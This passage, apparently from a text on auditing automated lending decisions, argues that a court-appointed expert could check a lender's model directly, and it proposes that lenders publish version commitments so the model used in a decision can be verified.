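Much of the cryptography in this section is unnecessary if the company shows its secrets to a court or authority, as in the compromise from the *Dun & Bradstreet* case. The court's expert can then run the model directly and tell the applicant whether the explanation passed. The expert only needs to know that it is the model the lender used for the decision. If lenders had to publish a commitment to each version of their model, keep a copy, and name the version in every decision letter, the expert could check the copy against the commitment in seconds.
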